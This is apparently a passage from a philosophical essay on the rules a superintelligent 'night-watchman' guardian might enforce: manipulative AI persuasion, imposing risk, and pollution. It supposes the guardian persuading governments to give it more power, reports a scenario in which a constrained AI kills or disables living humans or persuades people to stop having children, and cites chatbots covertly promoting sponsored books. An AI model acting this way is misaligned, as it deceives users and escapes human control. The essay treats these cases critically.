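A guardian that banned only false statements would allow it too. Yet Ruth may have drawn the wrong conclusion. Suppose she starts with even odds that the challenger is the better candidate, and each favourable fact multiplies those odds by 1.2. Twenty facts raise them to about 38 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. That would be reasonable if someone had picked the facts at random. But the campaign could have found twenty favourable facts about almost any candidate, so they should hardly have changed her mind. The guardian could call this a half-truth, as it would if a seller didn't mention a leaking roof. It is fairly clear that a seller should mention the roof, but a complete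 account of a candidate would have to include the other side's best arguments. If the guardian required that, it would end up editing every leaflet.

Still, a ban on false statements is worth having because the remedy, correcting them, is so mild. After an AI had lied to people about a conspiracy, Costello and colleagues had another AI correct the false claims, and belief in the conspiracy fell below its level before the lies. A guardian could do the same without silencing anyone. Ruth's messages would be harder to correct because they contain nothing false.

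A ban on hidden methods would let the campaign proceed only if it told Ruth who had sent the messages, that an AI had chosen them for her, and that it had left things out. She could then discount the messages properly, but she might not. When Salvi and colleagues warned readers about promotion and put a "Sponsored" label on the books, 55.5 per cent still chose one, a drop too small to be statistically reliable. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, and a chatbot instructed to be subtle got 40.7 per cent to choose a sponsored book. A ban on hidden methods would therefore stop the less effective version and allow the open one. Revealing that a persuader is a machine may not matter much either. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found, in an experiment with 955 people, that an AI persuaded people equally well when the researchers presented it as a human expert.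 Revealing the AI's loyalties might matter more, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT changed fewer minds when people thought it was politically biased.

If a ban on hidden methods applied to people as well as AIs, it would also cover wearing a suit to a job interview and much of courtship. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that romance often involves a lot of harmless manipulation, and requiring lovers to disclose their methods would probably mean less romance.

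The guardian could instead ban any influence that its target would reject on learning of it. This rule is appealing because it uses Ruth's own standards. It also handles a case that is difficult for the other rules, in which Tonya has left an abusive partner and Irving manipulates her into not going back. The rule allows this if she would thank him once she knew.

Salvi and colleagues came close to testing this rule. They let readers choose between their book and a dollar, then revealed which books were sponsored and let them choose again. At first, between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept their book. In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, that share fell by about 5 percentage points after the sponsorship was revealed, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book gave it up. By this rule, the chatbot wronged the readers who changed their minds but not those who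 still kept their book, though it had treated them all in much the same way.

Whether Ruth would reject a message also depends on how the guardian describes it to her. If the guardian told her that a machine had studied her husband's illness to get her vote, she would be furious. If it told her that a party had sent her accurate figures on something she cares about, she might not mind. Both descriptions are true, so the guardian would determine her verdict by choosing which one to give. Very successful influence can also make people approve of it, as when a recruit to a sect is grateful to the people who isolated him from his family. And because the guardian must decide before the message arrives, it would need a better simulation of Ruth than the campaign has.

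Under the remaining rule, people choose what reaches them, which applies the Archipelago's protection against unwanted media to each individual. Ruth might tell her AI assistant to block tailored political messages, or to show her each one alongside the other side's answer. The guardian would step in only against a campaign that evaded her settings, so if she had blocked nothing, the campaign could send her any message. This rule fits a night-watchman state better than the others do because the guardian needn't judge anyone's arguments.

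But some influence gets past any filter. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Alexander recalls that when he was dieting, colleagues kept leaving free doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and he always took at least one. Ruth's neighbour may repeat the campaign's figures over tea, and blocking that would mean policing their conversation. People can also filter out what they most need to hear. Someone who is sure that the moon landing was faked will probably block the AI that could change his mind.

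The filter will itself be an AI, made by a company whose interests may differ from the user's. Salvi's readers were using the kind of assistant that would do the filtering, and most didn't notice whose interests it served. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2026 that suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. So the right to choose a filter protects people little without a rule that the filter must work for the person who chose it. This rule is easier to justify than a general ban on hidden influence, because an assistant that secretly serves someone else deceives its user about what she is getting, which is close to ordinary fraud.

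### Policing influence and policing speech

People influence each other mainly by talking, so a liberal can object that an enforcer against bad influence would be a censor. Alexander's warning about indirect harms applies here, because a guardian allowed to take down a Marlboro billboard for leading some people to smoke could take down sermons, novels and party manifestos on the same grounds. A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* raised the possibility that an American superintelligence might set out to disrupt Chinese culture, or the reverse. The reader wrote that the guardian could prevent this, but that telling legitimate influence from illegitimate seemed more ambiguous than its other duties, and that a slight mistake might do lasting damage.

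A guardian that polices manipulation could also come to hold people's choices in contempt. The writer Sarah Skwire, responding to a book by two economists about manipulative marketing, suggested that they called sales practices manipulative because consumers made choices the economists thought irrational. A guardian that did the same could overrule a great many people in the name of their autonomy. Any guardian would also have to read everyone's messages to apply a rule about tailored or hidden ones.

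The reply to the liberal is that consent matters partly because people usually refuse bad deals. Suppose half the contracts on offer are good for the person signing, and people sign 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Nine in ten signed contracts are then good. If a persuader can get 99 per cent of people to sign either kind, only half of signed contracts are good, the same share as among all contracts on offer. Nobody has used force or fraud, but the guardian would be protecting transfers that no longer reflect what the signers want.

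Present AI is far less persuasive than that. In the 2026 experiments against debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But attitudes may be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, and found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and on behaviour. Anyone planning a guardian already assumes that superintelligence is coming, so it would be odd to also assume that AI will stay only as persuasive as it is now.

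A guardian could respect much of the liberal objection by regulating AI persuaders rather than people. Neighbours could nag, flatter and preach as they do now, but an AI would have to reveal whom it works for and refuse to mislead people with true statements. This seems technically possible, since GPT-5.2, one of the newer models that Costello and colleagues tested, mostly ignored instructions to promote conspiracy theories and argued against the theories instead. The liberal would answer that people increasingly speak through AIs, so limits on an AI's arguments also limit its user's. That is a fair point about a pamphlet someone drafts with an AI's help, but a weaker one about Ruth's twenty messages, which the campaign's staff may never have read.

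The guardian would be the most persuasive AI. Neyman suggests that a guardian without enough weapons might keep the peace by diplomacy, and he would let the major powers change its duties by consensus. If it can talk Russia out of invading Poland, it can perhaps talk every government into giving it more power, using only true statements and with their full agreement. A rule against force and fraud would not forbid that, so a limit on persuasion would have to apply to the guardian first.

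## When endangering someone counts as attacking them

A man puts one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, aims through a café window at a stranger and pulls the trigger. Five times out of six, the gun doesn't fire and she never notices him. If it doesn't fire, he hasn't touched her, robbed her or lied to her, but almost everyone would still want a guardian to stop him. They would also want the guardian to let a driver pass the café, even though the driver also gives her a small chance of dying.

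Both men impose a risk on her, which means they raise her chance of harm without her consent. Nozick thought such acts posed a serious problem for any theory of natural rights. If killing her violates her rights, how likely must an act be to kill her before it violates them too? A guardian that stopped every act with some chance of killing someone would have to ground all aircraft and ban driving, while one that never acted on a risk would let the man keep pulling the trigger. Its designers need a threshold between these extremes, and Nozick couldn't find a principled way to set one.

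### The stolen penny

Nozick considers a rule under which an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm to her (the harm multiplied by its probability) reaches a threshold that is the same for all acts. The obvious threshold is the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain to happen. The natural-rights tradition has no such minimum, because it holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights.

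Using the penny standard anyway gives absurd results. If a life is worth £2 million, a penny is a 200-millionth of that, so nobody would be allowed to do anything that gave another person a one-in-200-million chance of dying. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) describes a Sunday drive for pleasure that gives Jones, who lives near the road, a one-in-a-million chance of death. By the penny standard, the drive is as bad as stealing £2 from Jones, and the guardian must stop it.

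The comparison is a little unfair to the tradition, because someone who steals a penny from a billionaire does him practically no harm but still wrongs him by taking something that isn't his. If the wrong in theft doesn't depend on the size of the loss, the size of an expected loss may not determine whether a risk is wrong either. Nozick suggests in a note that a better theory might sort risky acts by something other than probability, but he knew of no satisfactory theory that did.

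### Waiting for the harm

The simplest answer is to ignore risks and deal only with harm that happens. One of Nozick's options comes close to this, since it permits a risky act as long as the person taking the risk compensates anyone he harms. Human courts could enforce that rule, and drivers who had to pay for their accidents would have a reason to be careful. But no one can compensate a victim who has died, and a driver with no money has less reason to be careful because he couldn't pay anyway.

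A guardian able to act beforehand wouldn't need to wait until someone had been killed. It could let the man at the café pull the trigger as often as he liked and step in only when the bullet was under the hammer. The rule would then be to prevent every harm that would otherwise occur, but not to interfere with risks that would cause no harm.

This works for a revolver if the guardian can see into the cylinder, but not when the guardian has to act before anyone can know the result. Suppose a chemist releases a new gas into an office ventilation system, and the guardian thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is poisonous. Once people have breathed it in, it may be too late to save them. The guardian has to decide while its estimate is still 30 per cent, so it still needs a rule about probabilities.

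### A limit on probability

Perhaps the designers should just pick a probability of violation above which an act is forbidden and below which enough good can justify it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers someone who believes an act is always wrong, whatever good it would do, but isn't sure whether he would be doing it. If he must avoid any chance of doing it, he can hardly act at all, and the same is true of a guardian that gives its own violations infinite weight. If he must avoid it only when he is certain, the prohibition almost never applies. The remaining option is a risk threshold.

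Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, show the trouble with thresholds through a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting him is the only way to save them, but nobody knows whether he means to kill anyone. Someone who thinks it always wrong to kill an innocent person has to say how small the chance of his innocence must be. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, and two such skiers are coming down two different slopes, each with an independent 0.6 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is allowed. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

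1 − 0.994<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1.2 per cent,

so shooting both is forbidden. Huemer points out that this breaks a very plausible principle, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong." If one act is fine whether or not you do a second, and the second is fine whether or not you do the first, then doing both should be fine.

If a million independent acts each have a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent, since 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.63.

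One repair is to apply the limit to the combined risk of everything an agent does, rather than to each act. Huemer tests this on criminal trials, because some absolutists, including Nozick, would allow force against the skier even if he meant no harm. If each juror had to stay within a personal limit, a jury that had already convicted one doubtful defendant would need stronger evidence against the next than a fresh jury would. A guardian would reach its limit sooner than any juror because it would do all the policing itself. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and the guardian arrests people only when the chance of innocence is one in 100,000, which is far more careful than any human police force. After about a thousand arrests, the chance that it has arrested at least one innocent person passes the limit, and it must never arrest anyone again.

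Another fix is to limit the risk to each potential victim. A million people could then each bear a tiny risk, as they do under any court system, because no one's risk would exceed the limit. Huemer objects with the example of a soldier who has three ways to end a just war, each of which would save many times more lives than it took. In this example, the limit is a 10 per cent risk to any one person.

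| What the soldier does | Greatest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a civilian | 10.1 per cent | 0.1 | Forbidden |
| Bombs a building with 500 people inside, with a 10 per cent chance that they are all civilians | 10 per cent | 50 | Allowed |
| Lets a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroys it, killing a million civilians | 10 per cent | 1,000,000 | Allowed |

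A guardian under this rule would destroy a city rather than shoot one man who was probably a soldier.

The limit also fails when several people endanger the same person. *Rights and Risk* (McKerlie 1986) calls this a conspiracy, although the people involved need not know each other. If two motorcyclists each give a pedestrian a 0.6 per cent chance of death and her limit is 1 per cent, their combined risk exceeds the limit and the guardian must stop one of them. Both are riding in exactly the same way, so the guardian would presumably have to treat the one who arrives second as the aggressor.

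A single limit also ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, imagine someone about to press a button for some modest benefit, where the chance of killing one person is just below the limit. She then learns that the button has the same chance of killing a million people. She obviously ought to think again, but the limit gives her no reason to. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, adds that a limit can't rank two acts that both exceed it. If an AI had to choose between killing a thousand people and causing human extinction, the limit would forbid both and give it no basis for preferring the first.

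### A right not to be put at risk

McCarthy thinks it is a mistake to look for a line at all. He holds that everyone has a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them, however small. Like Vallentyne in the case of the gun taken to save ten people, he thinks it can be permissible to infringe a right, so his view doesn't have to ban driving.

The heavier the burden an infringement puts on the person who has the right, the more good it must do to be permissible. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by expected harm, so a one-in-ten chance of 10 units of harm counts the same as a one-in-a-hundred chance of 100 units, or the certainty of 1 unit. Ordinary driving infringes many people's rights very slightly, and its everyday benefits are enough to justify it. Speeding usually isn't justified, but it may be if a passenger is critically injured. No amount of good would normally justify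 exposing someone to intense radiation without her consent.

This sliding scale deals with small risks to many people better than a limit does. In another of McCarthy's examples, Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour bears a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he dumps it in a river, a million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk. Dumping it in the river is far worse, because the expected number of deaths is one, compared with 1/100,000 for the pond. Yet a rule that forbade only risks to a person of one in 100,000 or more would forbid using the pond and allow using the river. On McCarthy's view, using the river infringes a million rights, which add up to a strong objection, though he admits that philosophers don't really understand how rights add up.

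McKerlie had already argued that they don't. He thought that Nozick's argument about risk could be answered, but that a theory of rights still couldn't handle risk, because it tests each act against the claims of individuals. If someone disposes of chemical waste by spreading the danger over many farms, perhaps no single farmer has a strong enough complaint to forbid it. McKerlie notes that the farmers could transfer their land to one corporation, whose rights would then forbid the same act. It would be strange if a guardian had to check who owned the land before it knew whether the dumping was dangerous enough to stop. McKerlie also thought that a right against risk leaves Nozick's problem unsolved, since someone still has to say how much risk violates it. McCarthy can reply that every risk infringes the right, but he must then say how much good is enough to justify each one.

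McCarthy would permit force against people who impose risks impermissibly, provided the force is in proportion to the risk. To know which risks are impermissible, a guardian would have to know what each act is for and what it is worth. It would let a car carrying an injured passenger go at ninety miles an hour, which is a clear improvement on a speed camera. But it would also have to decide whether a Sunday driver's enjoyment of the countryside is worth a one-in-a-million risk to Jones's life, and make the same calculation for swimming pools and large dogs. This is the difficulty with McCarthy's theory for a guardian, because a night-watchman state isn't supposed to judge the value of people's pastimes.

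To apply McCarthy's scale, the guardian must also discern people's motives. Suppose someone gets as much pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones, with one bullet in a million chambers, as from the Sunday drive. The risk and the benefit are the same, yet many people would allow only the drive. McCarthy suggests that they are responding to the agent's intentions, and that a theory of rights can accommodate this. That seems right, because the roulette player needs Jones there, while the driver would enjoy himself just as much if Jones were away.

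Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, denies that a moral prohibition weakens in proportion as the probability of breaking it falls. In one of his cases, a farmer in a hurry to sell his wheat considers driving his truck across fields where children often play, and they are too short for him to see from the cab. In another, it is harvest season, the children are strictly barred from the fields, and the truck carries food to a famine. Tenenbaum thinks that prohibitions apply mainly to intentional acts, and that risk changes which act a person is performing, so driving blind through a playground is a different kind of act from driving through an empty field. On this view, the driver shouldn't decide by multiplying the badness of killing a child by its probability and comparing the result with the good he would do. This would also explain why stealing even a penny is fully a theft,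 while driving to work isn't a fraction of a killing, despite the small chance of a fatal accident.

A guardian that followed Tenenbaum could avoid a lot of arithmetic, but it would need to know how to describe what people do. Nozick saw how hard this is when he tried to separate normal activities from unusually dangerous ones. Russian roulette can be described as a more dangerous way of "having fun", which everyone is allowed to do, and a factory owner using a hazardous new process can be described as "earning a living". The guardian could permit or forbid almost anything by choosing a broader or narrower description.

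### Exchanging ordinary risks

The legal scholar Charles Fried, whose idea Nozick discusses, started from the fact that nearly everyone both creates risks and bears them. You and I let each other drive past our houses, and we both gain because neither of us could live a normal life without endangering others a little. On this view, ordinary driving wrongs nobody because it is part of a fair exchange of risks. Playing Russian roulette on strangers is not part of that exchange because hardly anyone wants permission to do it.

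Some people get a poor deal, however, because they bear more risk than they impose. Nozick mentions children who die before they are old enough to impose similar risks on anyone else. A woman who walks everywhere also bears the risk of other people's driving and imposes almost none herself. Nozick thought it would be fairer for people to pay for each risk they impose, but that working out the payments would be enormously cumbersome. A superintelligence could at least keep track of the risks and calculate the payments.

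Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, argues that Nozick went wrong by treating each risky act as an isolated event between two people. He proposes public rules about who may impose which risks, judged by their overall results. Such rules suit a guardian well, because people can read them in advance and the guardian doesn't have to put a value on each car trip. But someone has to write the rules, and Rabinowitz thought that choosing who has the right to do so would take special principles, perhaps democratic ones.

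The rules would also change as the guardian made safer alternatives available. People accept the present danger from cars because they need to travel and someone has to drive. If the guardian could drive every car almost without accidents, anyone who insisted on driving would impose much more risk on others than the journey required. The neighbours could reasonably say that they had never agreed to exchange risks on those terms. A guardian that protected that exchange of risks might therefore ban human driving, even if people drove as well as they do now.

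### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the unforeseeable effects of ordinary acts cause much more trouble for anyone who believes in strict limits on doing harm than the foreseeable dangers discussed so far. A woman who drives to the supermarket for milk slightly delays many other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, so a delay of a few milliseconds can change which child a couple conceives. That child will affect other people, who will then have different children too. Over the centuries, the trip for milk will probably cause many deaths, for example through crashes involving drivers who would otherwise never have existed. It will also prevent many deaths, and nobody has reason to expect either number to be larger.

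If harms and benefits counted equally, they would cancel out, and the woman could buy her milk. But people who believe in constraints usually hold two other views:

- the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them;
- the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it.

Suppose that causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, and that her trip for a pint of milk will cause 100 deaths and prevent 100 others. The total is −200 + 100 = −100, and the benefit of the milk is too small to make up the difference. If she stays at home, people will still die in the future, but she will only have allowed their deaths. So she should stay at home, and in general do as little as possible.

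MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to shaking a box with a pair of enchanted dice inside. A low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone, and the person who shakes the box gets a dollar. Most believers in constraints would refuse to shake it, but MacAskill and Mogensen say these people shake a very similar box whenever they go out. They regard the conclusion that people should sit still as absurd, and think the best way for believers in constraints to escape it is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future.

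A guardian under a strict rule against causing deaths would have the same problem on a larger scale, since every arrest disturbs the traffic. Its designers might say that a harm isn't the guardian's doing if other people's free choices come in between. MacAskill and Mogensen give the counterexample of an arms dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator. The dictator does the killing, but the dealer still shouldn't make the sale, even if a competitor will. The dealer knows exactly what his customer will do, however, so the example doesn't rule out a narrower exemption for harms that nobody could foresee.

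D'Alessandro warns that an AI with this kind of morality might act against humanity as well as restrain itself. Suppose it expects people to use it to settle other galaxies and create vast numbers of new people, some of whom will suffer. It might count that suffering as harm it would cause. If its goal were to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it could decide to kill or disable the roughly 10<sup>10</sup> people now alive rather than help bring 10<sup>23</sup> or more into existence. If it were forbidden to commit any wrongs along the way, it might instead try to persuade people to stop having children.

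In the frightening first version, an AI kills now to do less wrong later. A side constraint rules this out, because it forbids violating rights even to minimise violations overall. D'Alessandro also grants that libertarian theories may avoid some of the danger, because conceiving a child doesn't obviously violate the child's rights, even if she will sometimes suffer. The version in which the AI uses persuasion is harder to dismiss, because a rule against force and fraud allows honest persuasion.

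D'Alessandro endorses a solution to the paralysis problem from Unruh (2023), who argues in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* that when an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The trip for milk will kill people, but as far as anyone can tell, it makes no particular person more likely to die. Its unforeseeable harms therefore count no more than the harms the woman would have allowed by staying home.

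MacAskill and Mogensen had considered a similar reply, and answered it with an example adapted from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be the pedestrian or a patient, so buying the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to buy it.

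The ambulance is a fair model of a guardian. A guardian that announced it would kill one innocent person whenever this saved five might well lower everyone's risk of an early death. If Unruh's principle applied to the policy as a whole, it would remove the special objection to the killings that Nozick's side constraint is meant to supply. The principle works better if it applies to each act when the guardian performs it. By then the ambulance has a particular pedestrian in front of it, and driving on turns her small risk into near certainty. This reading forbids the ambulance from running over the pedestrian but still permits the other woman's trip to buy milk.

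### Whose evidence counts

The woman is allowed to buy her milk because nobody knows whom the trip will harm. A guardian would know more than she does, though probably not everything. McCarthy assumes that whether an act is permissible depends on its expected consequences rather than its actual ones, but concedes there is a lot to be said for the other view. Expected consequences depend on whose evidence is used, however, and the guardian would often have different evidence from everyone else.

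Huemer describes Chris, who is working late and decides to walk down the hall to the restroom, not knowing that a hungry bear is roaming the building. Given what he knows, going is reasonable. Huemer says that Chris has an objective reason to stay in his office but no subjective one. A guardian would know about the bear. It would also know that many people whom human rules treat as dangerous are not about to do any harm.

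These harmless people are the best argument for letting the guardian use its own evidence. Nozick discusses an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. A ban on his driving protects other people from a danger that may not exist in his case, and Nozick asks why he should bear the whole burden of our inability to tell. A guardian might be able to tell, and could then let him drive every day except the one on which he was going to have a seizure at the wheel. He would have nearly all his freedom, and other people would be safer than under the ban.

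The same reasoning protects the man at the café. If the guardian can see that the next chamber is empty, then on its evidence the gun he is pointing at the window is harmless, even though on his own evidence he is giving a stranger a one-in-six chance of death. Most people would want the guardian to stop him anyway, because he is willing to kill her. But willingness to kill isn't a boundary crossing, and a guardian that acted on it would be policing character. If the guardian instead judged people by their own beliefs, it would stop the man at the café, but it would also have to stop someone who sincerely believed he could kill his neighbour with a curse.

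When an act is deadlier than it looks, a warning will often be enough. If a woman is about to give her guest a biscuit and neither knows that he is allergic to it, the guardian can tell them. This is as small a step as telling a buyer the truth about a gearbox. If there is no time for a warning, as when a child is about to run in front of a careful driver, the guardian would have to apply the car's brakes. The driver is an innocent threat, so the guardian may do this even under a side constraint.

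If the guardian stopped only the shots that were going to hit somebody, people would soon take its inaction to mean that a shot was safe. A man could fire into a crowd for fun, confident that the guardian would have stopped him if anyone were in danger. He would be right as long as the guardian never made a mistake. A general rule against shooting into crowds protects people when it does make one. Without that rule, if the guardian missed one lethal shot in a million and people fired lethal shots a thousand times as often, a thousand times as many people would die from its mistakes.

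The guardian's better evidence could also bring back the paralysis that Unruh's principle removed. Suppose it foresees that holding a burglar at a junction for a minute will raise one commuter's chance of dying in a crash next year by one in 10,000, and lower another's by the same amount. Human police could ignore both effects because they couldn't foresee either. The guardian would be knowingly raising a particular person's risk, so the constraint against doing harm would apply at full strength, and the more such effects it foresaw, the fewer burglars it could stop. McCarthy's sliding scale would let the guardian make the arrest if preventing the burglary did enough good, but the guardian would then constantly be weighing one person's risk against another person's property. If it counted only the effects that a human being could have foreseen, it could arrest burglars freely, but it would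 have to disregard some deaths that it could foresee.

Rand thought it essential that people can know the rules in advance, and using the guardian's evidence would also make that hard. A careful driver's car might not start on Thursday morning, although it started on Wednesday and she has done nothing different. The guardian can tell her that she would have hit a child at the second junction, but since she never makes the journey, she can't check whether that is true.

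## Pollution and other harms built from many small contributions

Driving carries only a small risk of a crash, but every trip puts exhaust into the lungs of people who didn't agree to breathe it. In Nozick's theory, an act can cross someone's boundary without hurting them, so a short drive through a town crosses thousands of boundaries.

In the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Libertarianism and pollution*, Zwolinski calls pollution an invasion at the microscopic level. He counts the sound from a garage band that makes a neighbour's eardrums vibrate and the electromagnetic radiation that a computer sends into her body. He says a libertarian who consistently refused to interfere with anyone in this way could only hold his breath and wait to die. The economist David Friedman, also a libertarian, raises the same difficulty in *The Machinery of Freedom*. He wants property rules that keep out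 machine-gun bullets and enormous laser beams but let in torchlight and the occasional molecule of carbon dioxide, and he asks what principle could determine where along that range an owner's rights stop.

### A pollutant that makes people itch

Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines a pollutant that comes from driving, flying, mowing lawns and making toasters. Its only effect is that people itch once a year, a little more if more of it has landed on their skin, but never enough to be more than annoying. If people own their skin, they have a right that nobody irritate it without their permission, so everyone who makes a toaster infringes the rights of many people.

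Believers in self-ownership have traditionally said that the size of a harm doesn't affect the strength of the right against it. This is why they can say that a government must not take someone's spare kidney, or some of her money, however little she would miss it. But the same view makes causing an itch as hard to justify as stealing a kidney. If the toaster factory's pollution makes millions of people itch, the factory would have to do enough good to outweigh millions of stolen kidneys. It would therefore have to close, along with most industry and transport and perhaps most uses of fire.

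If the size of a harm matters, the factory can stay open, because the benefit of toasters outweighs a little itching. But a small tax on a billionaire may then be justified too, if the money saves lives. Sobel accepts this in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*. He thinks the most plausible theory of self-ownership would often let people take a little money, or even hair, from someone who will hardly miss it and give it to someone in serious need. A guardian that followed this theory would no longer have the usual libertarian reason for refusing to run a welfare state.

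It would also need to measure how serious each infringement is. If it used an objective scale, other people would be deciding how much a woman's body matters, which self-ownership was supposed to prevent. If it went by how much she minds, her protection would vary with her temperament, and someone who cared little about religion would have only a weak right to religious freedom.

Sobel draws much of this argument from the philosopher Peter Railton. In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, Railton (1985) argued that natural rights in the tradition of John Locke, which people associate with leaving business alone, would restrict people severely if applied to pollution. They could forbid even a whiff of smoke. He added that theories based on these rights may be too lax about risks that never turn into damage, and so could permit a shot that misses.

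Ignoring any crossing that does less than some minimum amount of harm would not fix the problem because, as with a limit on risk, a million factories could each stay below the minimum and together make the air unbreathable. Counting only intended harms would be worse, since the owner of a smelter that poisons a village usually intends only to sell copper.

### Rothbard's retreat

Rothbard at first accepted the strict side of the dilemma. In 1970 he wrote that the remedy was to forbid anyone to put pollutants into the air, and added "Period." He repeated the demand in *For a New Liberty* and extended it to noise. According to the economics newsletter Bet On It, this set him apart from almost every other environmental economist. He compared complaints about the cost to industry to complaints that abolishing slavery would make cotton more expensive.

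In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), Rothbard still called pollution aggression, but his rules would make it very hard to stop. Smoke and bad smells count as aggression without proof of harm, but if people can't see or smell a pollutant, the victim must prove that it harmed her. In either case, she must prove beyond reasonable doubt that this polluter is responsible. She may sue only the person who emitted the pollutant, and she has no case if he was polluting there before anyone had developed her land.

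He drew the line at what people can sense because radio waves pass through everyone's house and he didn't want to ban radio. That is an odd line for a theory of ownership. If a man strokes a sleeping stranger's hair, he does her no harm and she never feels it, but hardly any libertarian would say he had left her alone.

Rothbard also held that when robbers act together, each is liable for the whole loss, because otherwise each could shrink his share by recruiting more robbers. Polluters usually act separately, so each owes only for his own part, and the victim has to prove how large that part was. Rothbard saw that people who sued over air pollution "generally will be able to accomplish very little", and he thought they would have to accept that. According to Econlib, the essay "completely vitiated his hard-line position" in practice. He thought people living beside a busy road would have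 more recourse in his ideal society, because somebody would own the road. They could sue the owner instead of ten thousand drivers, and he would then have a reason to keep dirty cars off it.

The rule about who was there first works well for his main example, an airport that has long sent noise over empty fields. People who later build houses there may complain only if the airport gets louder, which seems fair because they could hear the planes before they bought the land. The rule works badly for the atmosphere. British mills burned coal long before Indian power stations did, so the mills' successors might own a right to emit while the power stations counted as aggressors. Everyone born from now on will also arrive after the pollution started, but unlike the people who bought land near the airport, they won't have chosen to.

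### Who is harming whom

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the harm in such cases is reciprocal and that there need not be an aggressor. Smoke from a train hurts a farmer by damaging his orchard, but stopping the smoke hurts the railway, so a court has to decide which harm is worse.

Rothbard restates the argument with figures. The smoke does $100,000 of damage, and a device to stop it costs $80,000. If the farmer has a right to clean air, the railway buys the device, because that is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the railway has a right to make smoke, the farmer buys it. If the device costs $120,000, nobody buys it either way. So when bargaining is free, who has the right affects who pays but not how much smoke there is. Rothbard objects that the farmer cares a great deal about who pays. The farmer may also love his orchard so much that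 he wouldn't let the railway ruin it for less than $1 million, a sum he could never raise if he had to buy the clean air himself. In that case the amount of smoke does depend on who has the right.

Coase's approach may suit a judge who wants to make society richer, but it is little use to a guardian that may use force only against whoever started the conflict. The guardian can't always identify the wrongdoer by the direction of travel, although the natural reply to Coase is that the railway started it because smoke travels from the train to the orchard and nothing travels back. In *Sturgis v. Bridgman* (1879), a man's mortar and pestle sent vibrations into the property next door. The vibrations had always travelled that way, but they bothered nobody there until the doctor who owned the property built a consulting room. The court then ordered the man to stop. Rothbard thought it should have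 protected him because he was there first.

*Pollution and Minimizing Aggression* offers a libertarian version of Coase's idea. It defines aggression as imposing costs on other people, so both polluting and banning pollution count as aggression. Where the two conflict, it recommends minimising total aggression. A guardian that adopted this rule would follow something close to the utilitarianism of rights that Nozick rejected.

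Zwolinski (2014), in *Libertarianism and Pollution*, found none of the answers from Nozick, Rothbard and the philosopher Eric Mack entirely successful, but thought all three were heading towards a principle of "live and let live". Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014) traces the phrase to Baron Bramwell's opinion in *Bamford v. Turnley* (1862), a case about a man who burned bricks near his neighbour's house. Bramwell thought neighbours should put up with ordinary annoyances, such as the smoke from burning weeds, because they all cause them and all gain from being free to do so. Mack argues that owning things would be pointless if other people's rights stopped you from using them. He concludes that rights must allow minor, non-malicious intrusions, and that convention settles which intrusions are minor.

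This rule works well for bonfires. The blog Natural Rights Libertarian similarly defends general pollution rules on the grounds that everyone shares the benefits and the burdens. But the rule works only if people suffer roughly as much nuisance as they cause, and if minor intrusions stay minor when a great many people commit them.

### Twelve hundred barrels in a lake

Suppose the fish in a lake will die once it contains 1,000 barrels of a certain waste. One night, 1,200 factories each dump one barrel into it, and the fish die. Every factory owner can truthfully say that his barrel made no difference, because the other 1,199 would have killed the fish anyway. If the guardian judges each act by whether the fish would have survived without it, it will find that nobody killed them. Better information won't change this finding, because the owners are right about the facts.

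Rothbard's rule of separate shares could assign each owner one 1,200th of the damage. That is enough to bill them afterwards, but a guardian also has to decide beforehand whom to stop. If it lets in 999 barrels and blocks the rest, the last 201 owners become aggressors because they were slow. If it blocks everyone, it stops 999 barrels that the lake could have absorbed. Rationing each factory to slightly less than five-sixths of a barrel is probably the best policy, but that is the kind of decision a fisheries board makes, and a ban on force gives no reason to prefer it.

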